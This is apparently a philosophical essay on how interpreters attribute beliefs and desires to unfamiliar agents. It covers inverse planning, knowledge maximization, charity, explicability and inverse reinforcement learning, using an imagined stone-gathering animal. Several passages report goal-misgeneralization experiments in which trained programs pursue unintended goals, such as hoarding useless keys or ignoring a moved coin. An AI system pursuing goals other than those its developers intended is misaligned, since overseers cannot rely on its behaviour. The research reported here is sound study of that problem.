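We can extend the infants' assumption to agents with false or uncertain beliefs by asking which beliefs and desires would make an action a sensible plan. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe call this inverse planning in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues model people as working out three things together: what someone believes, wants and can see.

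Suppose a woman walks past an open bakery and looks around the corner, where a fish van sometimes parks. The van isn't there, so she comes back and buys bread. Most of us would conclude that she wanted fish and thought the van might be there, even though she bought bread.

Bayes' rule makes this precise in the model. We multiply each interpretation's prior probability by the probability that the woman would walk past the bakery if that interpretation were true. We then divide each product by the sum of the products, which is 0.3 in this invented example.

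| Interpretation | Probability beforehand | Chance that she walks past | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers bread | 50% | 5% | 0.025 | 8% |
| She prefers fish and expects the van | 25% | 90% | 0.225 | 75% |
| She prefers fish but doubts the van is there | 25% | 20% | 0.050 | 17% |

The middle column depends on how she makes plans. Observers could fill it in by imagining what they themselves would do with each set of beliefs and desires, or by using a general model of how people plan. Gordon prefers the first account, and notes that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum accept that either would fit their data. So a close match between people's judgements and such a model doesn't show that they are projecting.

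A separate model of an unfamiliar agent is more useful than projecting from oneself, because the observer can revise the model as she learns more about the agent. If she can only consult her own planning, she will predict the agent's behavior as if it planned as she does.

Suppose the shopper belongs to a species that nearly always walks to the end of a street before buying anything. The chance of walking past the bakery is then 90% on every row, so the probabilities are the same after her walk as before it, and we learn nothing from her walk about whether she prefers bread or fish. An observer who assumed she was taking the most efficient route would still be 92% sure that she wanted fish.

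## Would a different principle suit unfamiliar agents better?

An observer who has no idea how the shopper plans can still see that she has looked around the corner and that the fish van's space is empty. Whatever her species, she is now well placed to know that the van isn't there. Drawing on facts like this, the British philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that we prefer the interpretation on which an agent knows the most. This principle, knowledge maximization, requires the agent to be in touch with its surroundings but not to think as we do.

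### Why knowledge rather than truth?

*Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization* (McGlynn 2012) discusses Williamson's main example, in which a man named Emanuel wrongly believes he can read people's lives in their faces. Emanuel looks at a stranger, Celia, and decides she is, say, a retired judge who keeps bees and can't swim. None of this is true of Celia, but by coincidence it is all true of Elsie, whom Emanuel has never seen or heard of.

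When Emanuel thinks "she keeps bees", he is obviously thinking about Celia. But three of his four beliefs would be true if "she" referred to Elsie, and only one, that she is standing in front of him, is true if "she" refers to Celia. So an interpreter who counts true beliefs has to choose Elsie. An interpreter who counts knowledge will choose Celia, because Emanuel knows by sight that she is standing in front of him, whereas he could be right about Elsie only by luck. Similarly, Paul at Grandy's party can know that the man in view is holding a glass, but he could be right about the man in the garden only by luck.

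A simpler explanation is that Celia is affecting Emanuel's eyes and Elsie isn't. Williamson agrees that causes matter, but he wants to know which ones. Siantonas imagines looking at a picture of an Alpine valley on a computer screen. The glaciers that carved the valley and the liquid crystals in the screen both helped cause what he sees, but he naturally forms beliefs about the valley. On Williamson's view, this is because the valley is what Siantonas is in a position to learn about. This view may also cover beliefs about numbers, which don't seem to affect us at all.

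Williamson also wanted a general reason to think that beliefs tend to be true, and natural selection can't provide one by itself. Siantonas illustrates the problem with an ancestor of ours who walks north and reaches an oasis. We would normally say that she wanted water and believed there was some to the north. But suppose she instead wanted to join the audience of *Question Time*, a British television debate, and believed that it was to the north and that audience members take a drink when they are ready to ask a question. She would still have walked north and drunk the water.

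An interpreter could make similar substitutions for everything she ever did. Most of her beliefs would then be false, but she would still thrive. Natural selection acts on what she does, so it can't favour the ordinary beliefs over the absurd ones. This is the problem of the two boxes extended to a whole life. In *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement* (2004), Williamson concludes that evolutionary explanations assume what they should explain. Knowledge maximization does exclude the absurd interpretation, because nobody in the Stone Age could have known anything about a television programme.

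### Where do false beliefs come from?

If an interpretation is always better when it attributes more knowledge, it is hard to see why we should ever attribute a false belief to anyone. We might even have to interpret Stone Age people as talking about quantum mechanics, if that would credit them with more knowledge than their own theories of the world would. Williamson replies that words and thoughts refer to things in a fairly natural way, which rules out such contrived interpretations. McGlynn accepts that this may rule out the quantum mechanics interpretation, but doesn't think it ensures that we interpret these people as believing the largely false theories of their day.

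Siantonas's better answer is that beliefs share parts. Suppose Tom sincerely says that all bloofs are verns, that all verns are miggles, and that some bloofs are not miggles. Whatever the words mean, at least one of the three sentences is false if each word keeps the same meaning throughout. If thoughts are made of recurring concepts in the same way, an interpreter who assigns each concept a single meaning will have to accept some errors. The fisherman who takes in his sails when a boy whistles uses his concept of a storm on many other occasions, and on most of them he knows what he is talking about. If we changed the concept's meaning to make him right about whistling, we could no longer credit him with that knowledge.

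This works well for agents that speak, because the interpreter can hear the same word come up again. If an agent has no language, she has to find the recurring parts some other way, perhaps in its brain or in patterns of behaviour. Until she does, the principle gives her little reason to attribute any particular mistake to the agent.

McGlynn also questions whether we should want a guarantee that beliefs tend to be knowledge. It seems possible for a whole culture to be mostly wrong about religion, morality or science, and a principle of interpretation shouldn't rule this out. Williamson can allow for much ignorance, and Siantonas's point about concepts allows for much error. But the more error they allow, the less the principle reassures anyone who worries that our own beliefs about such subjects are false.

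### Thinking about someone without knowing anything about her

McGlynn's main objection is that we can think about things we know nothing about. Suppose Jane is in a trial of a hallucinogenic drug and seems to see several people in her cubicle. Only one of them, Helen, is real, and she looks no more solid than the others. Jane happens to focus on Helen and thinks "she is freckled" and "she has green eyes". These thoughts are true, and they are plainly about Helen.

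According to McGlynn, however, Jane doesn't know any of them. She knows she is hallucinating, so she has good reason to distrust her eyes. She could also easily have looked at one of the imaginary people instead and formed similar beliefs in the same way, and those beliefs would not have been true. Many philosophers, including Williamson, think that knowledge must be *safe* from this kind of error. A standard example is a driver who looks at the only real barn in an area full of painted barn fronts. He is right that it is a barn, but he doesn't know it, because he could easily have looked at a fake.

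If McGlynn is right about Jane, her thoughts are about Helen even though no interpretation of "she" would give her any knowledge. Siantonas replies that interpreting "she" as Helen ties with the rival interpretations, since none of them does better. Williamson already had a way of breaking ties, developed in response to a case from M. G. F. Martin. Someone looks at two identical pink sweets, picks out the left one in her mind and thinks "that's pink". She would know this whichever sweet she meant. Williamson suggests that by attending to the left sweet she has opened something like a mental file on it, and that anything more she learned in this way would be about that sweet. Likewise, if Jane's drug wore off, she would go on to add knowledge to the file she had opened on Helen.

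McGlynn anticipated this reply and has no counterexample to it, but he thinks it makes the link between thought and knowledge too weak to be interesting. If Jane's thoughts need only a *potential* connection with knowledge, we can no longer infer that most beliefs are actually knowledge, which was the point of the principle. Siantonas thinks the weaker link still explains why we don't have thoughts about everything that causes what we see. Suppose a nurse named Imogen helped with Elsie's plastic surgery. Imogen is then part of the cause of what anyone sees in Elsie's face, but people who look at Elsie don't have thoughts about Imogen. They would have to do something quite different to start learning about her, whereas Jane only has to wait.

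Siantonas admits that the reply is incomplete. Suppose a stronger drug blocks all input from Jane's eyes, and she hallucinates a woman who happens to look just like Helen. In this case she isn't thinking about Helen, even though the drug could wear off as easily as the first one. A defender of knowledge maximization has to explain why the possibility of the drug wearing off matters in the first case but not in the second.

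These problems are serious for an account of what makes a thought be about Helen, but they matter much less to someone who uses the principle as a method. An interpreter who asks whom Jane could be learning about will look around the cubicle and find Helen.

Siantonas himself proposes choosing the interpretation on which an agent has the best *dispositions* to know, meaning habits of thought well suited to gaining knowledge, whether or not they succeed on a given occasion. In one of his cases, a European named Beatrice accepts "all swans are white" until she hears reports of black swans in Australia, and then readily rejects it. If she had meant only European swans when she was young, her belief would have been knowledge. But her readiness to change her mind suggests that she meant swans in general all along and was wrong.

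### Unfamiliar senses and unfamiliar training

Knowledge maximization does rather well with the agent that steps around a magnet under a bare floor. An interpreter who has learned of its magnetic sense can ask what the agent could know by using it, without having to imagine having that sense herself. Suppose electric cables also run under some floors and feel exactly the same to the agent as magnets. The agent could then easily be wrong that there is a magnet under the boards, but not that there is a field, so the principle favours attributing the belief about the field. The normative and projective principles gave her no way to choose between these beliefs.

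The interpreter might still be mistaken. The agent may have jumped to conclusions, as people often do, in believing that there is a magnet. She would have to watch what else it does, such as whether it digs there when it needs iron.

The principle is less helpful when an agent's training has given it poor evidence. Karl knows that the 18 swans he saw by his lake were white, but he doesn't know what colour the next one will be. So we can't work out by counting what he knows whether he is 95% confident that it will be white or only 60%, though we can with Lewis's version of charity. Much of what an agent does depends on beliefs that fall short of knowledge.

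### Can a principle about knowledge tell us what an agent wants?

Siantonas accepts that his theory deals only with an agent's beliefs, not its actions or desires. He defends this with the case of a soldier named Miles, who shoots an approaching man in a yellow uniform. Most of the enemy wear yellow, but so do a few of Miles's allies, including the man he shot. Miles may have taken him for an enemy and wanted to shoot an enemy, or he may have recognised an ally and wanted to shoot an ally.

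Siantonas argues that we don't need a rule about reasonable desires to exclude the second interpretation, which makes Miles's belief true but gives him a perverse desire. Miles couldn't tell the two sides apart, so even if he had believed that the man was an ally, he would not have known it. The second interpretation therefore credits him with no more knowledge than the first. If Miles had checked carefully before he fired and found overwhelming evidence that the man was an ally, Siantonas would accept that he knowingly shot one.

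Miles's behaviour is still useful *evidence*. If a guide sees a snake, cries "Yorum!" and stands still, we can reasonably guess that "yorum" means a poisonous snake and not just any snake. Siantonas claims that the guide's behaviour helps us find out what he knows, and that this knowledge determines what the word means.

An interpreter can sometimes work out desires in this way without any principle about desires. If an agent watched someone put fish in box A and bread in box B, it knows where each is, so opening A shows that it prefers fish. If it didn't see what went into the boxes, its choice again depends on probabilities, which an interpreter can't work out by counting what the agent knows. Knowledge maximization also wouldn't help us tell Bob from Bob*, the two runners whose beliefs and choices match but whose desires differ in strength.

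Williamson's later account of desire might extend the principle. In *Acting on knowledge-how* (2022), he argues that desires consist in beliefs, usually about what would be good in some sense. For example, sheep want to eat irises, which are poisonous to them. Williamson suggests that the mistake in this desire is a false belief along the lines of "that's good to eat". He uses the account to explain practical reasoning, but an interpreter could combine it with knowledge maximization and prefer interpretations on which agents want what they know to be good.

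This has two difficulties. The first is that what is good depends on the agent, and an interpreter may not know what an unfamiliar agent needs. Williamson recognises this dependence when he relates a panda's reasons for acting to its need for bamboo. The second comes from Williamson's own example of Punk, who is generally disposed to do whatever he believes would be idiotic. Punk believes, correctly, that it would be idiotic to trash his flat, and on Williamson's account this belief *is* his desire to trash it. We could therefore know everything Punk believes about what is good or idiotic and still not know what he wants, unless we also knew how his beliefs lead him to act.

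### Asking what psychology can explain

In *Interpretation and Explanation in the Human Sciences* (1993), the philosopher of social science David Henderson defends his principle of explicability, which applies to desires as directly as to beliefs. It holds that an interpretation is good to the extent that our best psychology can explain why the agent would have the attitudes it attributes. Thagard and Nisbett wanted an empirical account of people's mistakes before anyone judged them irrational. Henderson thinks sensible beliefs need to be explicable too, and he does not prefer an interpretation just because it makes the agent's beliefs sensible.

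Charity then becomes a provisional rule. An interpreter who has just arrived in Ila's village has to start by assuming that people are right about sleeping dogs, since she has nothing else to go on. Once she has a rough translation and knows more about how people there think, she can replace this assumption wherever the evidence supports a better one.

The principle of explicability depends much less than the principle of humanity on the agent being like us. Some people with iron deficiency crave earth or clay, though most of us can't imagine a basic craving for a saucer of mud and Lewis thought one would be unintelligible. A doctor who knows that iron deficiency can come with such cravings can attribute one to a patient without sharing it. Similarly, the agent that walked to the collapsed bridge can't access on even dates what it learned on odd ones, and a psychologist who knew this could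 explain why it went there.

Risjord's *Woodcutters and Witchcraft* defends a related view, that explanatory coherence governs changes in interpretation. One of its examples comes from Wittgenstein, who imagined people who price wood by the area of ground a pile covers, whatever its height. If someone spreads the same logs over more ground, they say there is now more wood and charge more for it. A charitable interpreter could decide that they use "more wood" to mean "wood covering more ground", which would make the remark true. But she would still have to explain why anyone pays the higher price. If she learned that all their piles used to be the same height, so that area was once a good measure of quantity, she could explain both the remark and the price as an old habit that nobody has questioned.

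The drawback of the principle of explicability is that somebody has to develop a psychology of the agent first. Human psychology rests on a vast number of interpretations of what people said and did, most of which nobody seriously disputes. No such interpretations exist for a new kind of agent, so the principle gives no guidance at first and the interpreter has to fall back on charity. The psychology of language models, for example, is currently unsettled. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe the models' relationship to human cognition as still highly debated.

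Early charitable guesses can also distort the psychology that is supposed to correct them. Suppose the first people to study the agent with the odd memory see it walk to the collapsed bridge and record that it likes ruins. If later researchers treat this as an established fact, they may explain its later strange journeys the same way. They can avoid this mistake by treating the record as a guess and testing it. An agent that likes ruins should visit the bridge on odd-numbered dates as well as even ones, but this agent goes only on even ones.

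Researchers can discover some facts about an agent without interpreting it. They could discover the magnetic sense by moving a magnet under the floor and recording where the agent walks, before deciding whether it believes anything. Desires are harder to study this way. The same experiment would show that the agent avoids magnets, but researchers would still have to find out whether it dislikes the sensation, fears some danger or has merely learned that walkers lose their way near them.

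## Do the principles build in human-like goals?

An interpreter needs some idea of what an agent could want to decide whether it avoids magnets because it dislikes a sensation or because it fears some danger. A weak principle of interpretation requires only that the agent's desires cohere with one another, with its beliefs and with its actions. A principle can also require that the desires be ones the agent's life history would produce. The most demanding principles require that the desires be reasonable things to want.

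Suppose biologists are studying an unfamiliar animal on a shore. It picks up smooth stones, one at a time, and carries them to a hollow above the tide line. It eats mussels, but when the biologists let it choose between a stone and some mussels, it takes the stone over two mussels but not over three. A keeper raised the animal and gave it one mussel for each of the first ten stones it brought her. It has now been on the shore for a week.

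| Constraint on desires | Goal an interpreter would ascribe | Evidence that would change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Stones in the hollow, or anything else its actions would achieve if its beliefs were true | A storm clears the beach and it stops gathering, although there are stones in the next bay |
| Life history | Mussels, which stones used to bring | It goes on gathering long after it could have learned that stones no longer bring mussels |
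| Reasonableness | Something worth having that stones provide, such as a dry nest | It nests somewhere else and never uses the pile |

Charity and humanity can each include any of these constraints. Davidson usually stressed coherence, but in "Mental Events" (1970) he wrote that we try to see a person as "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by our own standards. Lewis used all three constraints.

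### Whatever its actions would bring about

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". Robert Stalnaker similarly defines desire in terms of action, in a definition that Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) quote in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. On his account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

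The definition doesn't mention food, comfort, safety or anything else people typically want. Chalmers thinks some link of this kind between belief, desire and action is probably part of what it is to believe and desire, so he expects it to hold even for AI systems whose psychology is otherwise very different from ours.

Coherence allows too many goals. The gatherer may want a pile of stones or a bare beach, or it may think the stones are eggs and want them to hatch. The biologists can test some of these suggestions. If a storm clears the beach, an animal that wants a pile should look for stones elsewhere, while one that wants a bare beach should stop. But if the gatherer does look elsewhere, an interpreter can still say it wants a bare beach by attributing another belief to it, for example that stones from the next bay will wash up here unless it removes them.

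In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis argued that some rival interpretations would survive every possible test. Suppose the gatherer never crosses the ridge behind the shore, and nothing on the other side ever affects it. On one interpretation, it is 90% sure that there is a green valley over the ridge, and it values a world with the valley at 10 and a world with a desert there at 0. On another, it is 90% sure that there is a desert, and it values the desert at 10 and the valley at 0. The average is the same either way:

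0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Nothing the gatherer does or sees depends on what is over the ridge, so interpreting it as an optimist who loves valleys predicts the same behaviour as interpreting it as an optimist who loves deserts.

These rivals all assume that the gatherer is good at getting what it wants. Without even that assumption, any goal can fit any behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

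Coherence also makes it easy for a system to count as having goals at all. An interpretationist can exclude a falling apple, because gravitation predicts its fall better than attributing a desire to it would. A thermostat is harder to exclude. Chalmers thinks it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, though he doubts that it has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who held in 1979 that we may ascribe wants to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. McCarthy thought such ascriptions were more straightforward for thermostats than for complicated machines, but less useful, because we already understand how thermostats work.

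An interpreter can set a higher standard by asking whether a goal explains an agent's behaviour better than a fixed rule with no goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on programs that move around a small grid. One program kept going to where its target used to be, and the test classified it as pursuing a goal, though the wrong one. Another had apparently memorised a single route and got stuck when it started from a new square. The test gave it only a 7% probability of having a goal.

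This improves on coherence alone, but it depends on which goals the interpreter considers. In the grid, every candidate goal was to reach a particular square, so a program whose goal was to walk in circles might have looked aimless. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to say in advance how probable different goals are. An interpreter listing candidate goals for the gatherer will probably start with things that people want.

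### What a life history explains

Lewis asked what Karl's evidence and training would have led him to believe and want. The gatherer's keeper rewarded it with mussels for bringing her stones, so it may have learned to gather stones as a way to get mussels. But John Stuart Mill pointed out in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people who first want money for what it buys often come to want it for itself. If the gatherer has changed in the same way, it now wants the stones themselves. Its history is the same in either case, so the biologists need to know whether animals of its kind undergo this change.

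Langosco and colleagues trained a program rather like the gatherer to explore mazes that contained keys and chests. They rewarded it only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and the training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. They then put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of the keys it already held, which appeared in a corner of the screen.

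An interpreter who knew only what had earned rewards would have said that the program wanted to open chests. One who thought of misers might have done better. But human examples can also mislead. Langosco and colleagues trained another program to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Young children usually extend a new name for an object to things of the same shape rather than the same colour, so an interpreter who used children as a model might have expected the program to choose the red line. The comparison is loose, because learning a name differs from acquiring a goal. But the training fitted both goals equally well, so the preference for yellow must have come from the way the program learned.

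Small details of an agent's history can also matter a great deal. In a third game, the reward was a coin, always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters then moved the coin, the program usually ignored it and ran to the end. But if they had placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the program was much more likely to go for it. An interpreter who knew only that the coin was "nearly always" at the end could not have predicted what the program would do.

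It was also unclear what the program was running towards. Its goal might have been to reach the wall at the end, or just to go right. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the program went straight through it all 114 times it got that far, which is good evidence that its goal was to go right. However, one part of the program estimated how much reward was still to come, and its estimates were highest just in front of the wall. An interpreter who looked only at this part would have concluded that the goal was to reach the wall.

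We rarely know so much about a natural agent's past. Natural selection gives the gatherer a longer history than its time with the keeper, but this doesn't settle what it wants either. Langosco and colleagues note that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet most people care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. Selection may have given the gatherer a desire for dry eggs, or a desire for stones, which happened to keep its ancestors' eggs dry.

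The keeper's mussels explain how the gatherer started to carry stones, which is compatible with its wanting stones now. A sceptic might object that once we know this history, we don't need to ascribe any goal to the gatherer, because it carries stones simply as a result of its training. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) answers similar arguments about language models by arguing that an explanation from training makes beliefs and desires superfluous only if it competes with them and is the better explanation. We can't predict from the mussels whether the gatherer will search the next bay after a storm, but we can from the hypothesis that it wants a pile.

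An agent's history is useful evidence about its goals only if the interpreter knows how agents of that kind acquire goals from experience. We know a fair amount about how human beings do this, so an interpreter who has no other evidence will tend to ascribe the goals that a *human being* with the agent's history would have.

### A saucer of mud

Anscombe imagined a man who says "I want a saucer of mud" and adds that he doesn't want it *for* anything. We would try to find out what seemed good about it to him. Perhaps the mud is a symbol, or he enjoys it, or he just wants something to call his own. If he rejected every suggestion, we would no longer understand what he meant by "want". But Anscombe thought that good takes many forms, and she required only that the man see something good in the mud, whether or not the rest of us agreed.

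Lewis wanted a stronger constraint to exclude interpretations like the one on which the gatherer loves deserts. In "New Work" and again in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), he held that when several interpretations fit an agent's behaviour equally well, we should prefer the one that ascribes the most reasonable beliefs and desires.

J. Robert G. Williams makes this idea central to *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). He distinguishes structural rationality, which requires consistency, from substantive rationality, which requires reasonable beliefs and desires. On his account, the correct interpretation is the one that makes best sense of an agent's actions, given its evidence, by both standards. If we used only the structural standard, we could interpret someone as believing and caring only about what happens inside a small bubble around her, and still find her perfectly consistent.

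An example from Warren Quinn also suggests that wanting involves more than coherence. Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, but not because he wants to hear music, news or even noise. Stalnaker's definition seems to imply that this man wants radios to be on. Quinn thought that this disposition alone doesn't make sense of what the man does or give him any reason to do it. Many people would agree that he has a compulsion rather than a goal.

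But some people with iron deficiency crave clay, which shows that a basic desire for something like mud is possible. The constraint is therefore much more plausible as a presumption that evidence can overturn.

The presumption initially favours the view that the gatherer is building a nest. Adélie penguins build nests of stones to keep their eggs above meltwater, and they fast for weeks during the breeding season. If the gatherer does the same, giving up a few mussels is sensible.

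But suppose the animal nests somewhere else and never uses the pile. An interpreter might suggest that it likes the feel of smooth stones, as many people do. If it instead gathered lumps of wet mud, chose a lump over two mussels but not over three, carried the mud to the same hollow and never used it, most interpreters would look much longer for a hidden purpose before accepting that the animal just wants mud. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, and interpreters treat them differently because *people* tend to like smooth stones more than mud.

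Any interpreter who relies on reasonableness has to say whose standards she is using. Davidson thought we have to use our own. In "Expressing Evaluations" (1984), he extended his argument about belief to values, and claimed that we can recognise a difference in values only against a background of shared values.

This argument is weaker for values than for beliefs. If someone had no true beliefs about whales, it would be hard to see how any of her beliefs could be about whales. But once we know that the gatherer can recognise stones and tell them apart from mussels, we can make sense of its wanting stones, fearing them or not caring about them. We need only a background of shared beliefs to understand what these attitudes are about, even if we share none of the attitudes.

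Davidson could reply that an interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together, so she has to assume some desires at the start. That is true, but she may not need many. The biologists could assume that the gatherer wants food when it is hungry, then use its trades between stones and mussels to measure how much it wants stones. They don't also have to assume that it values friendship or fairness, or that it would rather there be a valley than a desert over the ridge.

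On Williams's account, the relevant standards are those of rationality itself, and the interpreter may be wrong about them. What it is reasonable to want may also depend on what kind of creature one is. If so, a basic desire for stones might be reasonable for the gatherer. An account like this does not have to build in human-like goals. But an interpreter using it to find out what the gatherer wants would still have to rely on her own views about what is reasonable for such an animal, and she formed those views by living among people.

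### Sharing a way of reasoning without sharing ends

A defender of the principle of humanity can reply that we can share an agent's way of reasoning without sharing its goals. Someone secretly trying to lose a chess game to a child thinks about the board in much the same way as someone trying to win. Both work out what each move would lead to and pick the one that best serves their goal.

This reply isn't available to someone who accepts Lewis's 1974 version of charity as it stands, because that version assumes that we and the agent share basic values (V) as well as a method of forming beliefs (M). But an interpreter could drop V and keep M. She would then assume that the agent learns from evidence roughly as we do, and that it acts sensibly on what it has learned, but she would make no assumptions about what it wants. This can be surprisingly effective. Suppose the gatherer has now carried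 300 stones to the hollow since it left the keeper, and none of them has brought it a mussel. Altogether, 10 of its 310 stones have brought it food. If it follows Laplace's rule of succession, its probability that the next stone will do so is

(10 + 1) / (310 + 2) ≈ 3.5%.

It still gives up two mussels for each stone. To justify this trade by food alone, it would have to expect more than about 57 mussels on the rare occasions when a stone paid off, but the keeper never gave it more than one. The biologists can conclude that it probably wants stones for some other reason, without deciding whether stones are worth wanting.

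The argument depends on the shared method. An animal that never revises what it learned when young might still expect a mussel for every stone, though we would still have to explain why it gives up two mussels to get one. If its reasoning were as strange as that of the last people in Stich's series, whose beliefs we can't describe, there would be no shared method to rely on.

Even if an argument of this kind succeeds, the biologists learn only that the gatherer wants something besides food. They can narrow the possibilities by offering it rough stones, smooth pieces of wood and stones of different weights. If it takes the wood as readily as the stones, it probably cares about smoothness. But they will test only the features that occur to them, and they could easily miss one that matters to the gatherer if they can't perceive it.

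The reply is also less faithful to Grandy than it seems, because the relations he wanted an agent to share with us include how our surroundings give us desires. For example, people who are cold usually want to be warm, and people who see a child in danger usually want to help. An interpreter who requires an unfamiliar agent to share these relations will ascribe human goals to it. To avoid this, she has to apply the principle only to how the agent forms beliefs and acts on them.

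### Can evidence correct a bias towards human goals?

Starting with human goals may do no harm if the interpreter is willing to change her mind. Suppose the biologists are initially 95% confident that the gatherer wants stones only as a means to food, and 5% confident that it wants them for their own sake, so the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of food. Suppose each further month of gathering without a reward is three times as likely if it wants stones for their own sake than if it wants only food. After three months, the odds will be 27 to 19 in favour of its wanting stones for their own sake, a probability of 59%. After six months, they will be 729 to 19, or 97%.

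So even a strong bias may delay the biologists by only a few months. It could harm the gatherer more if they act too soon. They might think it is wasting its time on a mistaken search for food, and clear away its pile so that it goes back to eating mussels. If it actually wants a pile, it will have to start again and will eat even less.

The calculation also assumes that the true goal was on the list. If the gatherer wants to keep stones out of the sea and nobody has thought of this, no amount of evidence will make the biologists more confident of it. They may notice that none of their hypotheses predicts its behaviour well, which would be a good reason to look for new ones. An interpreter who uses human goals only as a starting point should therefore reserve some probability for goals she hasn't imagined.

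With these precautions, the reply works fairly well for someone trying to discover what an agent wants. Even when no evidence could correct her mistake, as with the valley over the ridge, the mistake will never make her wrongly predict what the gatherer does.

The reply is much less convincing as a defence of an account of what goals *are*. Such an account applies to all the facts, including what the gatherer would do in every possible test, so no further evidence could override the bias. If two interpretations fit all these facts equally well but one ascribes a more human-like goal, an account that uses human standards of reasonableness implies that the gatherer *has* that goal. Interpreters with different standards could get different answers without any of them being wrong about any further fact.

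An interpretationist could avoid this by removing the presumption about desires and keeping only standards for reasonable belief. These standards rule out some but not all of Lewis's rivals. The gatherer may have good evidence that there is a valley over the ridge, so suppose we fix its probabilities at 90% for the valley and 10% for the desert. It might value the valley at 10 and the desert at 0, or the valley at 0 and the desert at 90. The expected value is 9 in both cases, so it would behave the same way. Without some standard for desires, there is no fact about whether it prefers the valley or the desert.

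We can easily accept this about the gatherer, which may have no preferences about what is over the ridge, but it is harder to accept about ourselves. Someone who has lost touch with an old friend may hope that he is well, although she can't affect his life and will never hear from him again. She can say what she hopes, but her words are also behaviour, and an interpreter can reinterpret them to fit a different hope. Hopes like hers are the best reason to include a standard of reasonableness in an account of what desires are. They support a standard broad enough to cover people's hopes, but leave open whether it should apply to every other agent.

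Another way to avoid building in human goals is to use less demanding concepts of belief and desire. Chalmers considers the objection that what counts as a belief or desire might depend on the details of human psychology. He doubts that our ordinary words are so restrictive, but adds that if they are, we can define broader concepts that apply equally to other systems. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly defend "lean" concepts of belief and desire, which require little more than an internal state with a certain content and a certain role in producing behaviour.

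An interpreter can still bring in human-like assumptions when drawing conclusions from such a concept. Grzankowski and colleagues note that people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, and that it is unclear whether this discomfort is part of believing something or just tends to accompany it in humans. The same is true of the frustration people feel when they don't get what they want. If the biologists say, in the lean sense, that the gatherer wants a pile of stones, they can expect it to rebuild the pile after a storm, but they have no reason yet to think the loss upsets it.

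## Can goals be inferred from behavior without assuming how the agent reasons?

The biologists on the shore saw the gatherer give up mussels for stones and worked out from this how much it wanted the stones. Inverse reinforcement learning automates this kind of inference. A program takes a record of what an agent did in various situations and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The reward function describes the agent's goals by giving states or actions numerical scores. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000, partly to model how humans and animals learn and partly to give machines goals that are hard to write down.

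Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers inferred travelers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery from 110 million Google Maps trips, and used these preferences to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Inferring drivers' preferences from their trips requires an assumption about how they choose. A driver who takes the slow coast road may like the view, or may not know about the motorway. The *planner* is whatever turns an agent's goals into behavior, including the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs about the results of its actions. Most methods assume a planner and then infer the goals.

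### If we know how the agent plans

Even if we know how an agent plans, its behavior can leave some ambiguity about its goals. Suppose an agent plans perfectly and values a reward tomorrow at 90% of the same reward today. Whenever it knocks at a neighbor's door, the neighbor lets it in, and it leaves the next day. The agent might get no reward from knocking or leaving, or it might get a reward of 90 for knocking and −100 for leaving. On the day it knocks, the next day's −100 counts as −90 and cancels the reward for knocking, so the agent behaves the same either way.

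Then the agent moves to a street where nobody answers the door. If knocking gives it 90, it should knock all day, since it never has to leave. If it doesn't care about knocking, it has no reason to knock. We couldn't have predicted which from anything it did in the first street.

Rawat and Rust give the general form of this ambiguity. Without changing the agent's behavior, we can replace its reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s with

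r(s, a) + β·E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where β is the agent's discount factor (0.9 here), h assigns any number we like to each state, and E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the states that the action might lead to. In the example, h is 100 inside the house and 0 everywhere else. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this is the only ambiguity left if the agent's choices are noisy in a standard way.

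An agent that plans perfectly is harder to interpret than a noisy one because it always takes the better of two options, however small the difference. A noisy agent makes fewer mistakes when the difference is larger, so how often it errs indicates how strongly it prefers one option. Skalse and Abate (2024) confirm in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that assuming perfect planning leaves more reward functions consistent with an agent's behavior than assuming noise does.

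We can reduce this kind of ambiguity by watching the agent in more than one environment. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward function, up to a constant added everywhere. Inferring rewards is harder in games with several players. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) notes that the rewards compatible with an expert's play don't show whether the game is collaborative or competitive.

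### If we don't know how it plans

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows an agent's full policy, which specifies what it would do in every situation, but knows neither its planner nor its reward function. A planner p and a reward function R fit the policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function fits, because for any R some planner turns it into π. More observations don't help, since the observer already knows the whole policy.

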